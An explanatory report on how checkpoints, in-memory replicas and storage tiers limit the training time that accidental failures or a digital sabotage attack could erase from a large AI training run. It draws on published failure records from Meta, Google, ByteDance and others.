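# How checkpoints and spare copies of model weights limit what a digital attack on AI training can erase

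## What a training run saves and what an attack can take

Training a large AI model means adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, a little at a time, over weeks or months on thousands of chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). With so many chips, failures are frequent. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a figure of about one failure every three hours for a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. Engineers therefore have the training software write a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the run from which training can resume, to storage at short intervals. After a failure, the cluster loads the newest checkpoint and repeats any training done since.

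Checkpointing comes from scientific supercomputing, where it protected long simulations against hardware faults. It also limits the damage from sabotage. If an intruder halts a training run at noon and the project last saved its state at 11:50, the project loses ten minutes of progress, provided that the saved copy survives and its owners still trust it.

How much time an attack can take from a training run matters to states as well as to the company that owns the cluster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, which they consider fairly easy. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* lists options from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage. A reader commented on the post, without giving a calculation,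 that cyberattacks don't disable anything reliably or for more than "days to weeks". Wildeford and Delaney also doubt the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, sets the bar for effective sabotage at a delay of six months or more from digital and physical attacks together. Six months is thirteen times as long as two weeks, so it matters where a purely digital attack would fall.

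### Thousands of chips working in step

Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a new batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions were from the text that followed. They then calculate which way to nudge each weight to shrink the error (the full set of nudges is the *gradient*) and apply the nudges. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that steps averaged about 20 seconds in their tests at Meta.

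A model this large does not fit on one chip, so engineers usually divide the work in several ways at once. Different groups of chips handle different batches. Within a group, some chips hold the early layers and others the late ones, and within a layer several chips share each big multiplication. Each chip therefore needs results from other chips many times in every step.

According to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, all machines in a training cluster work from the same weights, and all must have the updated weights before any of them starts the next calculation. If one machine fails, its contribution to the update is missing and the whole cluster stalls, whereas when an ordinary web server fails, another server takes over its visitors.

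In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) crashed a single worker process during training on eight GPUs. They repeated the test across seven arrangements for dividing the work, one of them in two variants. Six of the eight set-ups halted completely, including the combined division that large models commonly use. The two that kept running coordinate their workers less tightly. In one, workers send in their updates without waiting for each other; in the other, each worker keeps its own copy of the model and averages it with its neighbours' copies. The averaging set-up processed 17.9% more examples per second after losing a worker, although the model did not learn detectably faster. The test was far smaller than a training run on a hundred thousand GPUs, and Aljbab and Barrak claim only that the structural findings, such as which set-ups halt, carry over.

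Engineers have begun to reduce the training time lost to hardware failures in the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, with up to 10 minutes for each restart. That can leave only 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44% of the time. Their remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each with its own full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. The others keep training, and the repaired replica fetches the current state from them. This cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises the share of time spent training to 80%. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a looser design with eight separate learners. In simulations of heavy hardware failure with a 5-billion-parameter model, it kept significantly more of the cluster doing useful work than a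 conventional set-up that can shrink and grow, and the resulting model was just as good.

Both designs need part of the cluster to stay healthy. If an attack stops every replica at once, there is no healthy peer to copy from, and the job needs a checkpoint from storage like any other training run.

### What a checkpoint holds

The weights alone are not enough to pick up a run where it stopped. Most large language models train with an *optimizer* from the Adam family, an update rule that keeps two running values for every weight: $m$, an average of recent gradients, and $v$, an average of their squares. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, write the update as

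$$W_{t} = W_{t-1} - \eta \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients have lately agreed with each other moves faster than one whose gradients keep changing sign. These averages build up over many steps, and a run that resumes without them can show large spikes or noisy updates.

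Storing some values at higher precision makes the checkpoint larger. The chips do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) because that is faster. To keep small errors from piling up, the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights (4 bytes each) and stores $m$ and $v$ at 32 bits. These extra running values are the *optimizer state*. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds several items from the machines' ordinary memory: the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the step count and the learning rate schedule. A run that resumed without them could repeat or skip data, or take steps of the wrong size.

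For a model with 405 billion weights (or *parameters*), the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the sums come out as follows.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit working copy | 2 | 0.81 |
| Weights, 32-bit master copy | 4 | 1.62 |
| Running average $m$ | 4 | 1.62 |
| Running average $v$ | 4 | 1.62 |
| Resumable state (the three 32-bit parts) | 12 | 4.86 |
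| Resumable state plus working copy | 14 | 5.67 |

Epoch AI uses the 12-byte figure, which leaves out the working copy because a project can recreate it by rounding the master copy. Sun and colleagues include the working copy, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter and makes a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. In the MLCommons benchmark, a 405-billion-parameter checkpoint is 5.29 terabytes, which falls between the two counts. The 14-byte count gives 5.67 terabytes, and the difference is probably a matter of units, since 5.67 trillion bytes is about 5,280 gigabytes if a gigabyte means 2^30 bytes. On any of these counts, the optimizer's data takes up most of the checkpoint. It accounts for 13.2 of the 15 terabytes in the benchmark's checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model.

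The whole resumable state is small by data-centre standards and would fit on one big hard drive. Epoch AI calculates that writing it takes 2.43 seconds at 2 terabytes a second, the storage speed of Meta's cluster. Coordinating the save is harder. Each GPU typically writes its own slice of the optimizer state, while the weights usually go into a single consolidated file, and the save is complete only when the slowest process has finished. If the run stops halfway through a save, its owners have to resume from the previous checkpoint.

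Running the model takes only 0.81 terabytes, but resuming training as if nothing had happened takes six times as much. If the weights survived an attack but the optimizer state did not, the project would lose some of its work, though probably nowhere near the whole run. It could probably start the averages again from zero and accept a period of worse training, or, if this stage of training was nearly over, begin the next one from the weights it has. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) holds that the optimizer state "cannot be omitted" for a successful restart, and Sun and colleagues at one point call recovery without it impossible. But the spikes and noise that they describe elsewhere suggest that a restart is possible, if rough.

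### The three parts of a delay

The time that an attack takes from a project is a sum:

$$\text{total delay} = \text{rollback loss} + \text{restart time} + \text{clearance time}$$

*Rollback loss* is the training progress made since the last usable checkpoint, which the cluster must recompute. *Restart time* runs from when training stops until it resumes on working machines. *Clearance time* is the time staff spend confirming that the systems and saved data are safe to use. If some of this checking happens during the restart, the overlapping hours are counted only once.

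Epoch AI divides the time lost to ordinary hardware failures a little differently, into saving checkpoints, lost progress and recovery. This report leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints because a project spends it whether or not anyone attacks. It adds clearance time because an intrusion, unlike a broken memory chip, is a reason to suspect the other machines in the building.

Restarting after an ordinary failure takes minutes. In tests by Salpekar and colleagues, finding replacement machines took up to five minutes, or much less with spares on standby. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The machines then had to load the checkpoint, and the first step could take several minutes instead of 20 seconds. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that recovery often takes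 more than 10 minutes on clusters of about 10,000 GPUs, but that figure includes the time spent recomputing lost work as well as restarting. All these figures are for cases where nearly all the machines are still fit to use.

Clearance time is very short when a part breaks outright. Wan and colleagues found that explicit failures, which produce a clear error message, are detected in about a minute, and that locating the faulty machine takes another 2 to 15 minutes. A closer parallel to an attack is *silent data corruption*, where hardware produces wrong results without raising an error. In one such case at ByteDance, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Those faults were accidental.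 Investigating a deliberate intrusion would probably take longer, because the attacker may try to stay hidden.

Checkpoints reduce the rollback loss, meaning the work done since the last save, but do very little to shorten the rest of the delay. If a project saves every 30 minutes, is attacked just before the next save, needs 10 minutes to restart and spends an assumed five days checking its systems, it loses five days and 40 minutes in total. Saving every 5 minutes would cut that to five days and 15 minutes. More frequent saving does not speed up the restart, which includes reading the checkpoint back. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this step alone takes five minutes for Llama 3.1 405B, where many groups of GPUs each need the saved state.

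The parts also affect each other, because the rollback loss depends on which checkpoints are usable. If the staff conclude during those five days that they cannot trust anything saved in the three days before the attack, the rollback loss grows from half an hour to three days. Older checkpoints give the project somewhere to go back to, but somebody still has to decide which of them to trust. The ByteDance teams already do something like this on a small scale. After changing their code, they sometimes go back several steps on purpose and check that the training curve repeats exactly.

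### Four aims of an attack

An attacker may only want to interrupt the run. This resembles a breakdown, which the cluster's operators have plenty of practice handling. Wan and colleagues show a 1,000-GPU job that went through 28 runs in ten days, some of them after deliberate stops for code changes. If the saved state is intact, rolling back loses little work, and most of the delay is clearance time. An attacker who can interrupt the run repeatedly sets it back further, because each interruption requires another restart and, most likely, a more thorough search.

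An attacker who deletes the saved state is trying to increase the rollback loss, the amount of training that must be redone. Training restarts from the latest surviving checkpoint, or from the beginning if none survives. Meta's published failure record for Llama 3.1 405B covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, which Epoch AI converts to about 880,000 GPU-days. Losing every copy at the end of that period would have erased at least that much work, since the period was only part of the run. If the attacker had missed a single checkpoint from a week earlier, only seven days of training would have been lost.

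Unnoticed corruption is worse in one respect, because the project saves the damage in its checkpoints. The chips combine their gradients in every step, so one machine's corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on all of them, as Wan and colleagues point out for faulty hardware. The project then has to return to a checkpoint from before the corruption began, and the rollback loss grows until someone notices. Recovery tools built for crashes are not much help. Aljbab and Barrak don't test silent corruption, and the mechanisms they compare rely on the surviving machines being sound. Delaney suggests that a state might falsely claim to have planted hidden code in a rival's training runs, and that the rival might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive work. A believable bluff would make the rival spend clearance time on unaltered models.

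Stealing the model doesn't delay the training run, so every term in the sum stays at zero unless the owners discover the theft and stop to investigate. The thief needs only one copy of the weights, from wherever security is weakest, and doesn't need the optimizer state. The owners lose their lead instead of time. Delaney observes that a country that can keep stealing its rival's weights may never fall far enough behind to want sabotage, though with fewer chips to run the stolen models on, it might still not keep up.

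## Reading the published failure records of large training runs

The best evidence on how quickly a training run recovers comes from accidental failures. Several companies have published how often their runs failed, what broke and how much time they lost. Most report some version of the *effective training time ratio*, the share of elapsed time spent on training that counts towards the result. A run with a ratio of 90% loses three days in every 30.

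### How often large runs stop

Meta published the best-known record in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected and came every 3.1 hours on average. (The 2.78 hours between hardware failures that Wan and colleagues quote for this run comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.) Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average. Software handled nearly all of the stops, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

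Meta lost a much larger share of its training time to failures two years earlier. *OPT* (2022) describes the training of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs over two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, the team estimates, more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, staff paused the run and tested the machines to find the bad ones. They removed more than 100 machines from the job, which used about 124 at a time if each held eight GPUs. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that failures took up 56% of the total time. Llama 3's training run lost less than 10% on more than 16 times as many GPUs.

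Larger jobs fail more often because they have more parts that can break. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, measured this on two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. Their data span 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. In the larger cluster, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time. The failure rate there was 6.5 per 1,000 servers per day, with eight GPUs in each server. From that rate, the study projects a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072. (It also gives 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which doesn't fit: the same rate implies 29 hours at that size, and about 7 hours at 4,096 GPUs.)

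The failure rate varies a good deal between clusters and over time. Meta's smaller research cluster had 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, while the larger one ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year. The Llama 3 run had 3.8 unexpected stops per 1,000 servers per day, and Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

That last figure casts some doubt on the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of that size would stop about every 50 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes corresponds to a rate of 6.4, close to that of Meta's older research cluster. With ten minutes lost per restart, a stop every 50 minutes would leave 80% of the time for training instead of 44%. Both percentages are too high because they leave out the work the cluster has to repeat, which *PHOENIX* (2026) puts at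 about 16.7 minutes per failure if the job saves its state every 100 steps.

Smaller runs show a similar pattern. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a mean time between failures of 56.2 hours on 504 GPUs, close to the 59 hours predicted by the failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs.

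The records can be compared only roughly, because the teams count different things. In the 504-GPU record, the training software logged 23 runs that ended abnormally, while the hardware monitoring logged 17 failure events. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between core hardware failures and a longest gap of 21 days. It also lists 36 failures of optical modules, the parts that connect network cables, or 19% of all hardware failures. That implies about 190 hardware failures, which would take about two years at one every four days, so the four-day average must cover a narrower set of faults.

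### What breaks, and how quickly anyone finds it

Meta's two published lists of causes show how much the mix can change within two years.

| Cause of unexpected stop | Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computing part) | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
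| Operating system faults and reboots | not listed | 77 (11.4%) |
| Communication time-outs | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Silent data corruption and numerical faults | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Everything else | 62 (14.8%) | 20 (2.9%) |
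| Total | 419 | 678 |

The percentages for Llama 3 are calculated from the counts. The paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The same error lowers its total for all GPU faults to 58.7%, when it should be 64%.

Faulty GPUs fell from first place to fourth because Meta's engineers fixed specific faults and isolated faulty chips more quickly. A firmware bug that left solid-state drives unable to write added to the drive and PCIe failures. Neither list has a row for sabotage. An attack that looked like a time-out or a crash would probably be recorded under one of the existing rows, at least at first. Kokolis and colleagues call finding causes "challenging and noisy", because a time-out can come from a bad cable, a bug in the model's code or a machine still waiting for data.

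ByteDance's record, published by Wan and colleagues, is broader, covering 778,135 training jobs over three months. Their system identified 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job hangs, slows down or goes wrong without a clear error message. (The rows of their incident table add up to slightly more, 39,687 and 6,096.) Engineers also deliberately stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. Even if every failure had hit a different job, about 94% of the jobs would have had no failures. The most common problem by far was an error from CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia's GPUs (19,968 cases). The next most common were overloaded processors (6,095), machines that ran out of memory (5,567) and hangs (5,506).

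ByteDance's newer monitoring detects an operating system crash in 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10, a crashed network card in 30 and a dead network switch in 60. Without it, most of these faults would go unnoticed until a time-out after about ten minutes. Hangs are harder to diagnose because every machine is waiting and none reports an error. In one case, engineers needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause by hand.

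Once the system has located the fault, training restarts after an average of 93 seconds for a CUDA error, but after an average of 71 minutes, and up to two hours, if the model has started producing invalid numbers. Problems that damage the calculation without stopping the job are slow to fix even when nobody is trying to hide them.

### From ratios to days lost

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google raised the share of time its largest Gemini training job spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97% by keeping several copies of the model's state in the memory of different groups of chips. After a failure, the job could recover from an intact copy without going to storage. Over 30 days, the increase adds 3.6 days of useful training.

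Google trained the models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own AI chips, spread over multiple data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When part of a group failed, the rest carried on at about 97% of normal speed, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers made while debugging the model. If the 93.4% includes those steps, about 89% of the time went into useful training.

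The ByteDance figure of "up to 97%" comes from a three-month run that trained a model of more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in that run, including 20 deliberate restarts. A 3% loss over 90 days is 2.7 days.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a less flattering record. The main training run of its 501-billion-parameter model lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and had a ratio of 77.0%, which means it lost five days. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. The other 3.3 days, or 80 hours, were spread over 103 recoveries, an average of 47 minutes each.

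The median time from failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. If every restart had taken that long, the total would have been 17 hours. Most of the other 63 hours must have been spent repeating lost work and on a minority of much slower recoveries. The ratio also leaves out the slowdown after each restart, when the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total. Fixes that included changes to the alerts, fault detection and checkpoint frequency raised the ratio from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps.

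Recovery also accounts for much of the lost time in other kinds of training. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) covers six models that choose what to show users. Their effective training time ratios began at 59% to 85%, and recovery from failures made up 43% to 74% of the lost time. After a round of improvements, the ratios were 80% to 93%.

The table compares the large runs. For runs of unpublished length, and for the research cluster's many separate jobs, the last column gives the loss per 30 days.

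| Run | Chips | Period | Effective training time | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 992 | about 60 days | 44% | about 34 |
| Largest Gemini job (2023) | not published | not published | 97%, up from 85% | 0.9 in 30, down from 4.5 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 54 days | over 90% | under 5.4 |
| Largest jobs on Meta's bigger research cluster (2024) | 2,048 to 4,096 | two days or more each | about 90% | 3 in 30 |
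| ByteDance, dense model (2025) | 9,600 | about 90 days | up to 97% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several groups of 8,960 | not published | 93.4%, or about 89% without repeated steps | 2.0 in 30, or 3.2 |
| Later Meta job (2026) | about 32,000 | not published | 95% to 97% | 0.9 to 1.5 in 30 |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 77.0% | 5.0 |

The definitions differ as much as the failure counts do, so a gap of a few percentage points between two rows means very little. Kokolis and colleagues include the time a job spends queuing for machines, and their 90% is partly an estimate that assumes each save and each restart takes five minutes. Reflection counts only steps that survive into the final model.

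These are also the runs that companies chose to describe. Wan and colleagues and Salpekar and colleagues were each presenting a system for faster recovery, so both teams had a reason to present results that favored the new system over the old one. The Llama 3 count covers only part of the run, and Google gives ratios for Gemini without a count of stops. None of the records comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company that abandons a run has little reason to publish its failure log. The typical ratio is probably lower than the table suggests. A company's first big run may come closer to Reflection's 77% than to ByteDance's 97%.

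### What accidents can show about attacks

The records show that recovery is routine. The Beam team restarted their job about five times a day, whereas many organisations find out whether their backups work only when they need them. During a later stage of training, Reflection logged 99 failures, and software resolved 89 of them without human help.

An attack that stopped the job without touching the storage or management software would therefore probably delay the run about as long as a breakdown does. If each stop lost 47 minutes, Beam's average, an attacker would have to stop the run about 220 times to delay the project by a week, and about 5,600 times to reach Delaney's six-month threshold. These figures exclude clearance time, which accident records do little to help estimate.

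A capable attacker, however, would have no reason to imitate an accident. Accidents usually disable one machine at a time, and companies plan their spares accordingly. Wan and colleagues describe simultaneous failures of several machines as extremely rare. For a job on 1,024 machines they keep four spares, which is enough in 99% of cases if machines fail independently. The most extreme case they test is a network switch failure that disables 32 machines. The K2 team kept four spare servers for a job that used 60. An attack that disabled several hundred machines would exhaust reserves like these, and the job would have to wait for repairs or continue on a smaller cluster.

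Some accidents are much bigger than that. Several power failures made Reflection's entire fleet of machines unusable, and the company still finished its model. The faulty drive firmware at Meta affected many machines that ran the same code. In late 2023, a driver bug was the main cause of job failures on the larger research cluster. Shared software faults like these resemble an attack more closely than a worn-out chip does. *PHOENIX* warns that failures may come in bursts, which would make the usual assumption of evenly spread failures too optimistic.

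*Gemini 2.5* gives a rough idea of how much time rare, severe failures can take. The chips were not computing for 6.6% of the run. About half of that time was lost to routine interruptions, which came several times an hour, and the other half to rare cases in which the automatic reconfiguration failed. The average time lost over hundreds of ordinary stops is therefore a poor guide to how much time a run would lose to one large, deliberate stop.

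The most important difference is that accidents generally leave the means of recovery intact. A restart depends on stored checkpoints, on the software that detects faults and assigns machines, and on accounts with permission to use both. These sometimes fail. ByteDance logged 1,104 errors in its distributed file system. Reflection's checkpoint storage became slow or unreachable several times, and its training job crashed when login credentials expired mid-run. These faults were temporary, and none of the records describes a run that lost all its checkpoints.

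The fastest recovery methods are also the most exposed to a large attack. Google and ByteDance both keep copies of the training state in the memory of other machines but, like Meta's replicas, those copies don't help if the whole cluster goes down at once. Every ratio in the table comes from a run whose recovery system was working most of the time, so we can't use the ratios to estimate how long a project would need to recover after losing that system.

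Laboratory tests have a similar gap. Aljbab and Barrak report on 142 combinations of training arrangement, recovery method and crash pattern, including nine that cannot work. Restoring the state from another machine's memory took about 17 milliseconds. Another method, which waits for a warning and saves the state just before the crash, took about 0.9 seconds. The researchers timed the crashes so that this save could finish first. That is reasonable for a cloud provider that announces when it will reclaim a machine, but a saboteur is unlikely to give any warning.

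Perfect timing only doubles an attack's expected rollback loss, because a failure at a random time destroys half a checkpoint interval of work on average and the worst-timed failure destroys a whole interval. In the 504-GPU record, operators who stopped the job soon after a save lost 3 to 6 minutes, while unexpected failures later in the interval led to losses of 2 to 3 hours. An attacker who knew the checkpoint schedule could reliably cause a loss at the top of that range, but could not exceed it without also damaging the checkpoints.

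Persistence gives an intruder a bigger advantage. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, the system cleared 22.7% of failures by trying again and another 32.5% by removing the machine that its checks had flagged. Neither remedy would remove an intruder who had access to the management software. The closest accidental equivalent is a recurring fault. On one of Meta's research clusters, a 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off their machines 548 times. In the Beam run, 19 attempts crashed again before the cluster had returned to full speed.

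Kokolis and colleagues also found 40 "lemon" servers that kept causing failures even though they passed the normal health checks. On the larger cluster, these were 1.2% of the servers but affected 13% of the daily jobs. Finding them took a statistical search through weeks of history. Once Meta's engineers could identify and remove such servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. An intruder could be harder to find than a defective server, because an intruder who noticed the search could move to a different machine.

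## Estimating the progress lost since the last usable checkpoint

To estimate how much progress would be lost, an analyst needs to know where the project keeps its checkpoints, how often it saves one to each location, and which events would destroy the copies there.

### Where projects keep their checkpoints

Large projects save the training state in several places at once. The quickest is ordinary memory (RAM). Each machine copies its share of the state from its GPUs into its own memory and sends a duplicate to another machine in the cluster. Some projects also write to the solid-state drives inside the training machines. Cluster storage, a shared file system that every machine reaches over the network, is slower, and a copy at another site is usually slower still. (Engineers often call cluster storage "remote" because it is outside the training machines, even if it is in the same building.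 Here, a remote copy means one at another site.)

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by which copies they leave intact. After a software crash, the machine still works and its memory still holds the checkpoint. If the machine breaks, the duplicate in another machine's memory survives. If a whole rack of machines loses power, both copies can disappear, and the job must load a checkpoint from storage. The table applies the same reasoning to larger events.

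| Where the copy is | Published saving intervals | One machine breaks | The whole cluster loses power or restarts | The whole site is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same machine | every step | lost | lost | lost |
| Memory of another machine | every step | survives | lost | lost |
| Drives inside the training machines | not published separately | lost, unless another machine has a duplicate | usually survives | lost |
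| Cluster storage | 5 minutes to 3.3 hours | survives | survives | lost |
| Another site | rarely published | survives | survives | survives |

These are accidents. An attacker whose account can delete files might also empty the levels that would survive a power cut.

Copying to memory can be fast enough to do after every step. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues compared three ways of saving at every step on up to 16,384 GPUs. The conventional method, which halts training while it writes the files, paused the largest job for 13 seconds per step and cut its speed to 43% of normal. ByteDance's own method sends the copies when the network is otherwise idle. It paused training for at most 0.04 seconds per step and reduced the speed by less than 0.9%. Each machine keeps its duplicate outside its own working groups, because the operators sometimes remove an entire group to get rid of one faulty member.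 With this arrangement, the run loses about one step of progress when a machine breaks.

Google sells a similar system to its cloud customers, described in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025). Previously, customers could save only every 30 minutes, and after a failure they waited up to 30 minutes to load the checkpoint. In the new system, each machine saves to its own memory, and the software then copies the data to a nearby machine for speed and to one in a different part of the cluster that is less likely to fail at the same time. The software also backs up selected checkpoints to Google's storage service. A job on thousands of machines can restart from the memory copies in under a minute. Google Cloud's user guide, *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, describes the storage backup as a fallback for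 when no checkpoint survives inside the cluster.

The last checkpoint in persistent storage can be much older than the copies in memory. MaxText's *Emergency checkpointing*, which documents Google's reference training code, gives a default interval of 10,000 steps for saving to persistent storage and advises saving locally far more often. At the 20 seconds per step that Meta reports for its largest cluster, 10,000 steps take 2.3 days. A team training a large model would probably shorten the interval, but one that relied on its copies in memory might never notice that it had left the default in place.

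Han and colleagues tested what happens when the copies in memory are lost. Their system keeps a compressed record of the changes at every step and makes a full checkpoint every 50 steps. The duplicate goes to a machine in the same rack, because rack failures are rare and nearby copying is fast. On a 20-billion-parameter model, recovery took about 9 seconds after a simulated software crash and 18 seconds after the loss of one machine. After a simulated power cut to all the machines, recovery from the copy in storage took 24 to 26 seconds. The test cluster had only 16 GPUs in four machines, and those times cover only loading the checkpoint and catching up. The system also made each step 11% to 15% longer with 40-billion-parameter models, a much larger slowdown than with ByteDance's system, although the researchers had overloaded the machines as a stress test.

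Salpekar and colleagues describe Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs, which places 10 to 20 replicas in different data-centre buildings, so a fire in one building would leave plenty of copies in the others. Restarting the whole job clears the memory in every building, so one replica writes the state to persistent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

Epoch AI argues that once a project keeps several copies in memory, individual hardware failures hardly matter. The remaining danger comes from events such as earthquakes, fires and power cuts, which only checkpoints in remote storage can survive. An attack that takes down the whole cluster would erase the progress made since the last storage checkpoint. Those checkpoints are minutes to hours apart, while copies in memory are seconds apart.

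### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the work that a failure destroys, but it takes time away from training. The best interval between saves balances these two losses, and it depends only on the time $c$ that each save holds up training and the mean time between failures $M$.

Suppose a project saves at an interval $t$. It pays $c$ once per interval, so saving uses up a share $c/t$ of its time. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, $t/2$. With one failure per $M$, repeated work uses up a share $t/(2M)$. The total share of time lost is

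$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

The loss is smallest where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\frac{c}{t^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad t = \sqrt{2cM}$$

At this interval, the project spends as much time saving checkpoints as repeating lost work, and the two together come to $\sqrt{2c/M}$. The formula leaves out restart time because the project has to restart after every failure, however often it saves.

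The rule is much older than large language models. *SPARe* (2026) credits it to Young (1974) and Daly (2006). Epoch AI derived it independently and only later learned that Young had published it first. Engineers still rely on it. For example, *Leto* (2026), which introduces a faster recovery method, uses Young's formula to set the checkpoint intervals of the systems it is compared against.

For Llama 3.1 405B, $c$ is Epoch AI's 2.43 seconds for writing the checkpoint. The failure rate of one per 50,000 GPU-hours gives an $M$ of 3.05 hours, or 10,986 seconds, on 16,384 GPUs. The best interval is then

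$$t = \sqrt{2 \times 2.43 \times 10{,}986} \approx 231 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 4 minutes, and the lost share is 2.1%. Half of that goes to saving and half to repeated work.

This is a model's optimum, not Meta's reported practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta aimed to shorten the pauses and save more often, but gives no interval. The 2.43-second save time is optimistic, because it assumes that the save uses the storage's full sustained speed and that coordinating thousands of machines takes no time. If each save paused training for ten times as long, the best interval would be 12 minutes and the lost share 6.7%.

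Meta's failure record gives a rough upper limit on the real interval between checkpoints. The run lost less than 5.4 days in all. If the 419 unexpected stops accounted for all of that loss and restarts were instant, each stop lost at most 18.6 minutes of work on average. Stops at random moments lose half an interval on average, so the interval would be at most 37 minutes. Restarts did take time, so Meta probably saved more often than that.

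The intervals published by other projects vary widely. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's cluster, which typically saves every 5 minutes. The machines write to cluster storage in the background, at more than 10 gigabytes a second each, so a save takes a few seconds. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the square-root rule for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, and gives an interval of 48 minutes. That interval would be optimal if, for example, the job failed once a day and each save delayed training by 48 seconds. Google Cloud advises that the best interval can range from minutes to several hours, depending on the job and the size of the cluster.

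On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, a save took about 18 seconds and a failure came every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. For most of the run, the team saved every 2 hours and 14 minutes. That was three times too long, but by the formula it raised the share of training time lost only from 1.3% to 2.2%. In the final stage of training, the team shortened the interval to 82 minutes, which brought the loss to within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

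The formula also explains why ByteDance saves at every step. If a memory copy delays training only by a 0.02-second pause, the best interval between copies at Llama 3's failure rate is 21 seconds, or about one step at Meta's pace.

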